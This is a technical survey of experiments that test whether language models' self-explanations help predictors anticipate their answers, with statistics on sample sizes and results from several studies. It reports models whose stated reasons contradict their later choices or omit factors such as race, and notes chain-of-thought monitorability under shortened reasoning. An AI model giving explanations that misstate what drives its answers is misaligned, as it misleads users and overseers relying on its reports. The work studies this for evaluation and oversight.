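Predicting whether a model will approve a loan avoids most of these difficulties. A yes/no answer has at most one bit of entropy, so a ceiling of four bits, or 27, doesn't limit the estimate. The explanation can be long and varied because nobody has to estimate its probability. The predictor only uses it to estimate the probability that the model will approve the loan.

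The tester can also estimate an easier quantity, the average log loss of one fixed predictor. Because this is an ordinary average, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples, provided no single loss can be very large. McAllester and Stratos show that for losses between 0 and F, the sample average is within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true average with probability 1 − δ. If the predictor's probabilities are all kept between 1% and 99%, F is 6.6 bits. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin is then 0.29 bits.

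That margin is a worst case. In the earlier loan example, the predictor was right 70% of the time without the explanation and 90% with it, and the saving averaged 0.412 bits per follow-up. If its errors with and without the explanation were unrelated, the standard deviation of the saving would be 1.10 bits. A thousand independent follow-ups would then give a 95% margin of about 0.07 bits, which is small enough for most purposes.

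The saving is still only what that predictor gained from the explanations, so the usable information may be higher or lower. Suppose the best predictor in the class has a loss of 0.80 bits without explanations and 0.55 with them, a saving of 0.25. An imperfect predictor with losses of 0.95 and 0.60 would show a saving of 0.35. The explanations help it more because it uses the applications less well.

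### Trained and prompted predictors

A tester can fine-tune a predictor, training it further on examples of the explained model's answers, or can prompt a language model with instructions. Fine-tuning comes closer to the definition of usable information. It can reduce what Anwar and colleagues call the information gap, since the predictor learns how this particular model's reasoning leads to its answers. But it needs hundreds or thousands of answers from each explained model, and the test has to use original inputs that are not in the training set, or the predictor may just memorize them.

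A prompted predictor needs no training data and is more like a person reading the explanation for the first time. But a small gain may come from a poor prompt, and it may be impossible to measure the gain in bits. For example, Mayne and colleagues had each predictor make a single guess per question, which is enough to calculate accuracy and NSG but not log loss.

If a company sells access to the predictor model without revealing its probabilities, the tester can estimate them by running the model repeatedly and counting its answers. Ten runs that all end in "approve" suggest a probability of 100%, and a single refusal by the explained model would then produce an infinite loss. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) mentions the usual remedy for online codes, which is to add a small count to every possible answer in advance. If the tester adds one to both "approve" and "refuse", ten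 approvals out of ten become 11/12, or 92%. The predictor's loss is then always at least about 0.13 bits, however sure it is. More runs lower this minimum but cost more money.

Even when probabilities are available, they may be distorted, like those of the predictor that always gave "99.9%". Perez and colleagues guarded against overconfidence by rescaling each model's probabilities using examples set aside for the purpose. In a test of explanations, the tester should rescale the probabilities from the two rounds separately. Otherwise, an explanation that only makes the predictor less confident could appear informative.

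The explained model adds noise when it answers the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well a predictor could do if it always knew the explained model's most likely answer. This predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were almost equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but they are 46% and 38% of those estimated maximums. A comparison that ignores randomness therefore misses a difference between the two models.

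Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing noise by setting the explained model to always give its most likely answer, because this changes the behaviour under study and can even increase the variance between questions. Miller recommends using the model's probabilities directly where they exist and otherwise averaging several answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. Extra runs on the same follow-ups are therefore often an easy way to narrow the error bars.

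### How many follow-ups does it take to detect five points?

Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 60% to 65%. The predictor answers every follow-up in both rounds, so the tester can compare the two guesses directly. For each follow-up, let D be +1 if the explanation corrected a wrong guess, −1 if it spoiled a right one, and 0 if it made no difference to correctness. The average of D is the simulatability gain δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gain, the tester needs

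N = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

independent follow-ups, where σ² is the variance of D. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, works out this very case for two models with accuracies of 60% and 65% and a correlation of 0.3 between their results. The variance is 0.327 and the answer is 1,028.

A correlation of 0.3 means that the explanations correct about 19% of the guesses and spoil about 14%. If they instead correct 7.5% and spoil 2.5%, the gain is still five points, but the variance is only 0.0975, so just over 300 follow-ups are enough. A pilot study can show which case is closer. Kotawala also warns that several standard calculators give sample sizes for two separate groups, and that applying the usual correction for paired answers to their output gives 515 in the first case, half the correct number.

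Follow-ups that share one original input are not independent, because they also share an explanation, and a misleading explanation will probably make several guesses wrong at once. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that ignoring this grouping gave a standard error of 0.44 points when it should have been 1.34. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

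With m follow-ups for each original, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between values of D within a group. If r is 0.1, the 1,028 becomes:

| Follow-ups per original | Follow-ups needed | Originals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,028 | 1,028 |
| 5 | 1,440 | 288 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 150 |

Using twenty follow-ups per original helped against leakage, but it means the 3,000 follow-ups come from only 150 originals. The bank therefore needs only 150 explanations. Asking five predictors about the same follow-ups would produce 15,000 guesses, but it would not make up for having too few originals.

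A sample large enough to detect a gain may still be too small to measure it precisely or to compare two kinds of explanation. With the numbers in the table, a measured gain of five points has a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 8.5 points. Distinguishing two kinds of explanation whose gains differ by one point would take roughly 25 times as many follow-ups.

Dividing the gain by the room for improvement widens the error bars further. In this example the baseline accuracy is 60%, so NSG is 12.5%, with an interval from about 4% to 21%. If the margin on the gain is one point, the margin on NSG is about three points when the baseline is 65% and twenty when it is 95%, ignoring uncertainty in the baseline itself. It is safest to pool all the follow-ups before dividing, because if a predictor gets all twenty variants of one application right without the explanation, that application has no room for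 improvement and its NSG is undefined. To get the interval, the tester can resample the originals with replacement, keeping each one's follow-ups with it, recalculate NSG from scratch, and repeat this a few thousand times.

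## Do language models' self-explanations help predict what they do?

Self-explanations usually help modestly in predicting what language models do. In a 2026 experiment on 18 models, they removed between a ninth and a little over a third of predictors' errors. Two earlier results, from 2023, were less encouraging.

### Early results

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* tests whether a model's explanation of one answer predicts its answers to related questions. In one example, GPT-4 says it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says the opposite. The paper defines "precision" as the share of implied answers that match the model's real ones. An explanation's "generality" is one minus the average similarity between the follow-up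 questions it settles. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it settles a wider range of questions. The paper found that generality and precision were unrelated.

On yes/no questions of fact, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's had about 77%. Whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer made little difference. To check that the measure could distinguish good explanations from bad ones, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

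Annotators rated the plausibility of four explanations for each question, and these ratings were almost uncorrelated with the explanations' precision (a correlation of 0.01), though the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.39. The researchers conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make the explanations more precise. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because each explanation implied an answer to only about six of its ten follow-up questions. This makes the estimate of its precision rough, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Still, the result agrees with Hase and Bansal's earlier finding with students.

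Mills and colleagues tested prediction with and without explanations, a comparison the precision score lacks, and found that no kind of explanation improved the predictions. Their yes/no questions covered twelve topics, such as hiring decisions and power seeking. Each question came from a template with five blanks and fifteen possible phrases for each blank, and the test questions used some phrases that were missing from the predictor's examples. The predictor, GPT-4, received ten similar questions with the explained model's answers and then gave a probability for the answer to a new one. When explanations were included, it also received one for each of the ten answers. It never received an explanation of the answer it had to predict, which rules out leakage.

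The explained models were Flan-Alpaca, with three billion parameters, and Vicuna, with seven billion. The explanations included the model's own step-by-step rationale, a similar question with a clearly different answer, and two kinds of lists of influential words. The score was the KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better. For Flan-Alpaca, it averaged 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For Vicuna, it averaged 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. Vicuna's own rationales gave the worst score, 0.10, but nearly all of the increase came from one topic, situational awareness, where the divergence rose from 0.12 to 0.27.

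GPT-4 could use a good explanation. When Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula, a rough description of the formula in words lowered the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and giving GPT-4 the actual weights lowered it to 0.16. Ten people who made predictions for a sample of the questions also got no clear overall benefit from the language models' explanations. So the rationales probably contained little useful information. But both models that wrote them were small, and a predictor that has seen ten answered questions has less left to learn from an explanation than one that has seen only one.

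### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues gave their predictors that single answer. They tested 18 models from five families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In six of their seven datasets, the model reads a description of a person and makes a yes/no prediction, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will soon leave. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another.

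For follow-ups, they looked for another record in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids describing people who couldn't exist. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that edits one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at forty or later. Moral Machines has no fixed list of features, so they paired dilemmas with the same kinds of characters in different numbers. They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all. Five language models made the predictions.

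The explained models' average accuracy was between 39% and 67% on the six datasets that have right answers, so a predictor could not do well simply by working out the right diagnosis or income. An explanation had to help the predictor anticipate the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows results for ten of the models, including the rate of "highly misleading" explanations, meaning those after which all five predictors guess wrong.

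| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | Highly misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
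| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

NSG rises with each increase in size across the six Qwen models, from 0.6 billion parameters to 32 billion. But Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest of all, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%). Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly and that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability. Letting a model reason for longer raised NSG slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not at all for GPT-5.2.

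The subject made a much larger difference. Averaged over the models, NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes records and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas in Moral Machines. On the dilemmas, explanations from six of the models, including all four Gemmas, reliably made prediction worse. NSG for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4% (95% interval −44.9% to −17.4%). Scores were also low on questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, at 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The datasets differ in too many ways to say why, but a good average on medical records doesn't guarantee a good one on moral questions.

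Randomness in the models' answers explains part of the shortfall from 100%. It limits Qwen3-32B to the 77.8% mentioned earlier, which accounts for about 22 of the 64 percentage points it falls short.

Other models' explanations of the same answers helped nearly as much as self-explanations, with an NSG two to four points lower. So not all of the gain comes from what a model knows about itself.

### When all five predictors are wrong

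Given Qwen3-32B's explanations, the five predictors were wrong on 18.6% of follow-ups on average. All five were wrong together on 7.4% of follow-ups, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. These shared failures account for about two fifths of all the wrong predictions, so using a second or third predictor offers limited protection against a bad explanation.

The label "highly misleading" is a little too strong. An explanation can receive it even if every predictor would have guessed wrong without the explanation. It can also receive it because the model happened to depart from its most common answer, in which case even five predictors who understood the model perfectly would all be wrong. The ceiling on Qwen3-32B's score implies that this happens about 6% of the time, so randomness could account for much of its 7.4%, but not for most of the 6.2% for Gemma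 3 27B, which departs from its most common answer less than 3% of the time.

The models' inconsistency in one moral dilemma is harder to excuse. A car can continue straight into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women of the same professions who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that when the numbers are equal, a car should not swerve into pedestrians. When the men and women changed places, it contradicted this explanation by choosing to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

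Mayne and colleagues ran each version only once, so the models may have been choosing more or less at random between equal numbers of deaths. Even then, their stated principle would not have determined their choices.

Explanations can also mislead by omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main factor. The follow-up question described a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age and education. All the predictors predicted that the model would give the same answer again, but it gave the opposite one. The explanation had not mentioned race or marital status, and we can't tell which of them mattered because both changed at once.

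Despite such cases, the wider pattern doesn't suggest that models hide prejudice. In the income data, highly misleading explanations were no more common when the follow-up changed the person's race, sex or age than when it didn't. They were 40% or 60% more common (the paper gives both figures) when it changed the level of education. In the breast cancer data, the largest increase was 83%, for changes to radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

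### Which kind of explanation helps most?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compares models' self-explanations with feature attributions from MExGen, an outside tool that, like LIME, varies the input to find the parts that most influenced an answer. The researchers put MExGen's results into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", so that a predictor could read them like any other explanation.

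The explained models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters. Each read a passage from Wikipedia and either answered a question about it or replied that the passage contained no answer. The follow-up was a randomly picked question about the same passage, which gave 1,204 pairs of questions. The predictor, GPT-5-mini, had to produce the model's exact answer.

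| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (points, range over three models) |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The same, plus the most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's explanation after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words only | −1.1 to 0.6 |

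The clumsy template helped predict behaviour far more than the fluent rewriting did. An outside tool that pointed to one sentence helped more than the explanations the models gave after answering. A second predictor, DeepSeek-R1, also improved most when given the reasoning that came before the answer.

Part of the gain in the top row may be leakage, where the reasoning gives away the answer to the follow-up question. In the paper's example of a success, the follow-up asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning is supposed to concern a different question, but it begins "The context does not mention the Office of Eastern Medicine", which answers the follow-up. Perhaps the original question was about the same office, but if this happened often, it inflated the gain. Llama's reasoning also helped the predictor with other models' answers, by 18.2 points on average,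 compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. Much of the gain therefore probably came from information about the passage.

Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to the user were consistently more helpful than the reasoning that preceded them. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanation 135, so the useful part of the reasoning may have been harder to find. The prompt also called for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors, whereas the Wikipedia models had to give concise justifications. Neither experiment is enough to conclude that one position is better in general.

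### Explaining summaries and medical advice

People can't be expected to predict a whole summary word for word, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, break an explanation into separate points and measure precision, the share of those points that a new output follows. For example, if a model explains that its summary should include the key event and a quotation, and the next article contains both, the next summary should include both. The test uses only follow-up inputs that contain everything the explanation depends on.

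They tried this on news summaries and on answers to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website. In the part that people annotated, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 81% to 89% for summaries and 51% to 59% for medical advice. In a larger automated run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, precision was 66% to 93% for summaries and 46% to 66% for medical advice. Explanations of summaries also applied to a wider variety of follow-ups.

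Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe a skill better than they describe their use of knowledge. But the comparison favours summaries, because the models had to explain their summaries only in abstract terms, and "include the key event" is true of almost any competent summary. As with the earlier precision score, there was no round without explanations for comparison. Medical advice, by contrast, can change for good reason when a patient adds a detail. Someone with chest pain during exercise should get different advice after mentioning a new caffeine supplement, even though every symptom in the first explanation still applies.

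The human part also used small samples, with 15 explanations for each task and style. GPT-4 Turbo correctly broke 96% of the summary explanations into points, but only 57% of the medical ones. Some of the low medical scores may therefore come from errors in this step.

### Does shorter reasoning predict less?

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers train models to use fewer words. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined how this training affects NSG. They trained three models of four to eight billion parameters on competition mathematics, using three methods to shorten the reasoning. One method cuts the reasoning off at a fixed limit. Another, L1, puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. The third rewards a correct answer for being shorter than the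 model's other attempts at the same problem. They tested L1 at three target lengths, which gave 15 combinations of model and setting. They then repeated the test of Mayne and colleagues on the same seven datasets, with the reasoning as the explanation and three of the same predictors.

Before the training, NSG was between 30% and 38%. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, in the worst case from 38.4% to 20.3%, and hardly changed in three. In the remaining one, Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 65% shorter and NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

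The falls came more from the trained models becoming less consistent than from lost content. Lower consistency reduces the best score that any explanation could reach. The researchers estimate that this accounts for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 cases, assuming that a model would otherwise have kept the same fraction of its attainable score. Across all 15, the change in NSG correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

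On the diabetes records, for example, Olmo3-7B before training predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. That rule is easy to state and apply, and NSG was 76.7%. After one version of the L1 training, the model predicted diabetes in 91% of runs for patients in the diabetic range, about half for the prediabetic and a quarter for those with normal glucose. NSG fell to 11.8% because the model's reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk, but its predictions no longer followed glucose reliably.

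Lewis-Lim and colleagues also separated follow-ups where a model's answer changed from those where it stayed the same. Where it changed, the reasoning of the original, untrained models lowered the predictors' accuracy by two or three points. The overall gains of 9 to 14 points must therefore have come entirely from follow-ups where the answer stayed the same. In one example, Olmo3-7B answers no for a patient with low genetic risk and yes for an otherwise identical patient with medium risk. In its reasoning, the model sets genetic risk aside and settles on glucose. All three predictors guess the change correctly without this reasoning, but guess wrong when they read it.

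This is a serious limitation for the refused loan applicant, who wants to know what would get the loan approved. An explanation can make a reader's predictions much more accurate just by making the reader less likely to expect a change. In 10 of the 15 combinations, training for brevity lowered accuracy by another three to eight points on the follow-ups where the answer changed.

Shortening the reasoning did less harm to its use in detecting the influence of hints. When the researchers planted a hint about what a user wanted to hear, a monitor could detect its influence about as well from the short reasoning as from the long. For misleading hints in medical questions, detection became much worse only under the heaviest compression. All of these results come from small models trained on mathematics, and none of the tests involved long tasks with many steps.

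### Accuracy is not bits

Of these researchers, only Mills and colleagues scored the probabilities that a predictor gave. The others counted right guesses or matching points, so we can't tell whether explanations lowered or raised the predictors' log loss. For example, explanations from Qwen3-32B raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. If the predictors' confidence had matched their accuracy both with and without explanations, the explanations would have lowered log loss by 0.17 bits per follow-up, a fifth of the initial uncertainty. If the predictors had instead become 99% sure of every guess after reading an explanation, the explanations would have raised it by 0.38 bits.

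An average Qwen 3 explanation is 135 words long, which takes about 750 bits to encode at the rate used earlier for ordinary prose. Even at the favourable figure of 0.17 bits gained per follow-up, it would take some 4,300 follow-ups to gain that many bits.

Counting right guesses also gives no credit for honest uncertainty. Mayne and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence, which happened only about 2% of the time. In one moral dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked a case "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If that is true, the best prediction for the follow-up is 50%, but a predictor that must name one answer can't give that probability. Mayne and colleagues suggest comparing the predictor's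 probabilities with the explained model's instead.

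## How much depends on the predictor and the test questions?

If an explanation barely improves a predictor's guesses, it may contain little information about the model. It may also contain plenty of information that the predictor ignored because it already had a guess of its own. The measured gain can be the same in both cases, but the bank may need better explanations in the first and only a better predictor in the second.

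### Predictors that solve the task themselves

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, looked for signs that predictors ignore explanations. The models being explained were text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography, and the predictors were four language models with up to 15 billion parameters. In the fullest version of the test, the predictor received 20 texts with the classifier's answers and explanations of those answers, then predicted the classifier's answers to 20 new texts. The classifier misclassified half of the texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have matched the classifier only half the time.

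In the version with the least information, the predictor had only a description of the task and the names of the classes, and had seen none of the classifier's answers. On several datasets it still matched the classifier more than 70% of the time. Agreement on correct answers can't fully explain this, because only half of the classifier's answers were correct. A predictor that matched all of those would still have to match 40% of the errors to reach 70% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably the same texts mislead both models, or some of the "errors" are mistakes in the dataset's labels.

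Explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four predictors, but their content seemed to matter little. For a choice between dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked dentists to words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another counted "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" against them. The average score was 71.2% with either method. On film reviews, the predictors gave the correct label almost every time, whatever material they had. Since the classifier was wrong about half of these reviews, the predictors must have matched it only about half the time. Poché and colleagues also tried telling the predictor to reproduce the classifier's answer "even when you would otherwise disagree", but this mostly lowered the scores.

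Poché and colleagues hypothesize that predictors solve the task themselves, and that the explanation changes few of their answers. They add that this doesn't prove the predictors didn't use the explanations. The explanations may have been poor, and the experiment included none that was known to be good. Mills and colleagues had included one, the weights of a simple formula, and their predictor was able to use it.

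The experiment also differs from the loan test in ways that probably made the explanations less useful. The classifiers could not explain themselves, so the explanations came from outside tools and another language model. The new texts were not close variants of the explained ones, and the predictors had to answer without reasoning first.

### Hiding the class names

An obvious remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". The predictor then can't solve the task directly, because it can infer what the labels mean only from the examples and explanations.

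Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with an explanation that only names the class. For example, it links Class_0 to "surgeon" but contains nothing about how the classifier recognises a surgeon. This explanation scored higher than every real method in all the tests with hidden names. Once the label was linked to "surgeon", the predictor could go back to solving the task itself, which is a form of the leakage described earlier. Removing the names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because a description such as "performs operations" reveals the class just as well.

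Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation of this kind in any test with hidden names. They also advise testers to use several predictors, preferably capable ones, and to report the results for each. Testers should repeat the measurement on enough random samples to get stable estimates, and report the size of an effect as well as whether it is significant. They should choose tasks that the predictor can't easily solve, and give extra weight to cases that the explained model gets wrong.

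Weighting the errors makes sense because a model's errors are where its behaviour differs from what any competent reader would expect. But if the bank's model makes a doubtful decision on one application in twenty, a test in which half the decisions are doubtful doesn't measure how much the explanations help with ordinary applications. The bank would have to report results for doubtful and ordinary decisions separately, or reweight them to match their actual proportions.

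### Stronger predictors gain less

Mayne and colleagues avoided the easiest shortcut by using tasks on which the explained models were often wrong. Their results still depended heavily on the predictor. Without explanations, their three weaker predictors were right 65% to 68% of the time, and explanations added 11 or 12 points. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right 78% and 79% of the time without explanations and gained only about 5 points. Dividing by the room for improvement doesn't remove the difference, since NSG comes to between 33% and 36% for the weaker predictors and about 23% for the stronger ones. (The two stronger predictors answered only about a sixth as many questions, so the comparison is not exact.)

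All five predictors expected the explained model to change its answer too often, and the gains came partly from correcting this mistake. When the model had kept its original answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17% to 12%. This fits Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that explanations helped only on follow-ups where the answer stayed the same. A general remark that small changes to a question seldom alter the model's answer might have produced much of the same improvement without explaining any answer.

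The models' rankings were more stable than their scores. The five predictors largely agreed on which of the 18 explained models had more helpful explanations, with a coefficient of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Leaving out any one predictor barely changed the combined ranking. So it is safer to conclude that one model's explanations are more helpful than another's than to quote either model's NSG as a property of that model.

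But even a ranking depends on the baseline. In a test on the Qwen 3 family, Mayne and colleagues hid the original question and answer from the predictor in the round without the explanation. Qwen3-0.6B, which had the lowest NSG in the main experiment, now had the highest in its family. This model gave almost everybody the same answer, so a predictor could learn a lot from seeing one of its answers. With the new baseline, the gain included that information as well as what the explanation added.

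### Which follow-ups are fair?

Mayne and colleagues discuss three ways a follow-up input can make a test uninformative. One is that it may differ too little from the original input. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants with late payments unless they have both a guarantor and ten years in the same job. If an applicant has neither, adding only one doesn't change the refusal, so a test that makes one change at a time would never reveal this rule.

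A follow-up may also be incoherent or irrelevant. Some earlier tests inserted random words into the input, and others produced impossible people, like the patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at forty. A good explanation need not cover such cases.

Finally, a follow-up question may test the model's general knowledge instead of its stated reason. Mayne and colleagues take an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A dollar bill weighs about a gram, so a model with the right weight for the bill will answer yes if it applies the same reasoning. But the predictor can't get the bill's weight, or the model's estimate of it, from the explanation, so a wrong prediction is weak evidence against the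 explanation.

Reducing one of these problems worsens the other, because larger changes test more of the explanation but also introduce more factors that it never mentioned. Mayne and colleagues compromised by allowing two features to differ. When they tested Qwen3-32B with limits of one, three and five features, NSG fell steadily as the limit rose. A tester could therefore raise a model's score just by choosing follow-ups that are closer to the original question.

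### Seven sets of questions for the same explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) kept the explanations fixed and varied the follow-up questions. The explained models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, answered yes/no questions from StrategyQA. Three sets of follow-ups came from language models asked to invent related questions, and four came from specific kinds of edit. The predictors were GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1. Twenty-eight volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, also predicted GPT-4's answers.

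| Follow-up | Example of the change | GPT-4.1's gain (points) | People's accuracy without explanations (%) | People's accuracy with explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a key term | A car becomes a sports car | 15.1 | 76 | 80 |
| Change the strength of a word | "All" becomes "some" | 23.4 | 82 | 84 |
| Add a relevant fact | The animal is a wild tiger | 1.0 | 76 | 82 |
| Reverse an assumption | France has a president, not a king | 18.6 | 36 | 40 |
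| Invented by a language model (three sets) | | 14.9 to 20.5 | 46 to 58 | 47 to 58 |

GPT-4.1's gains were measured using only GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, while the volunteers also saw explanations that GPT-4 wrote after answering. With the same explanations and predictor, the gain ranges from 1 to 23 points depending on the follow-up questions. When the follow-up adds a relevant fact, GPT-4.1 already predicts 82% of the answers without an explanation, leaving little room for improvement.

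The weaker predictor again gained more. Averaged over all the explained models and follow-ups, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 30 to 32 points and GPT-4.1's by 15 or 16. (These averages are approximate, because a few of the published accuracies are higher than the share of questions the predictor attempted, which is impossible.)

The scoring rule inflates all these gains because Hong and Roth let the language models decline to guess and counted this as a wrong answer. In the case of the 23-point gain, GPT-4.1 attempted 39% of the questions without explanations and 66% with them, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted only rose from 84% to 85%. If it had tossed a coin for every question it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 63% to 73%, a gain of 10 points instead of 23. The explanations still helped, mainly by leading GPT-4.1 to answer questions it had previously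 declined, but comparing these gains with Mayne and colleagues' figures would be misleading because their predictors had to guess every time.

The volunteers also had to guess every time, and their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be due to chance, or to practice, since the round with explanations came last. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If they had stated probabilities, their log loss might well have increased.

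The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that had no effect on the model's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. The language models were poor substitutes for the volunteers, making the same yes/no prediction only about 60% of the time.

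Explanations changed predictions in opposite directions in the two experiments. Mayne and colleagues' predictors expected the model to change its answer too often, and explanations made them more likely to predict the original answer. Hong and Roth's predictors chose the original answer too often, and explanations generally made them less likely to do so. The model's answer changed on about half of the invented StrategyQA questions, so predicting the original answer was a poor strategy there. The effect of an explanation therefore depends on the mistakes a predictor would otherwise make on a given set of questions.

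### Edits to real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues based their follow-ups on things that models had done without an experimenter prompting them to. Their system, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out surprising behaviour. It then edits the prompt in various ways to find the cause, and collects 30 new responses after each edit. Another model counts how often the behaviour occurs, using the same yes/no question each time. Finally, a judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

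In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the real range is 2 to 11. When the investigator changed only the input names, to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded anything in between. The false claims are plausible, because each comes from an edit the investigator thought worth trying. They also filtered out claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not recur in a second run. This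 left 1,294 claims about Gemma, and the main finding was the same without the filters.

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third is a sparse autoencoder with a short description of each dictionary entry. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

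| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| … and answers to questions about activations | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| … and descriptions of activations | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| … and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

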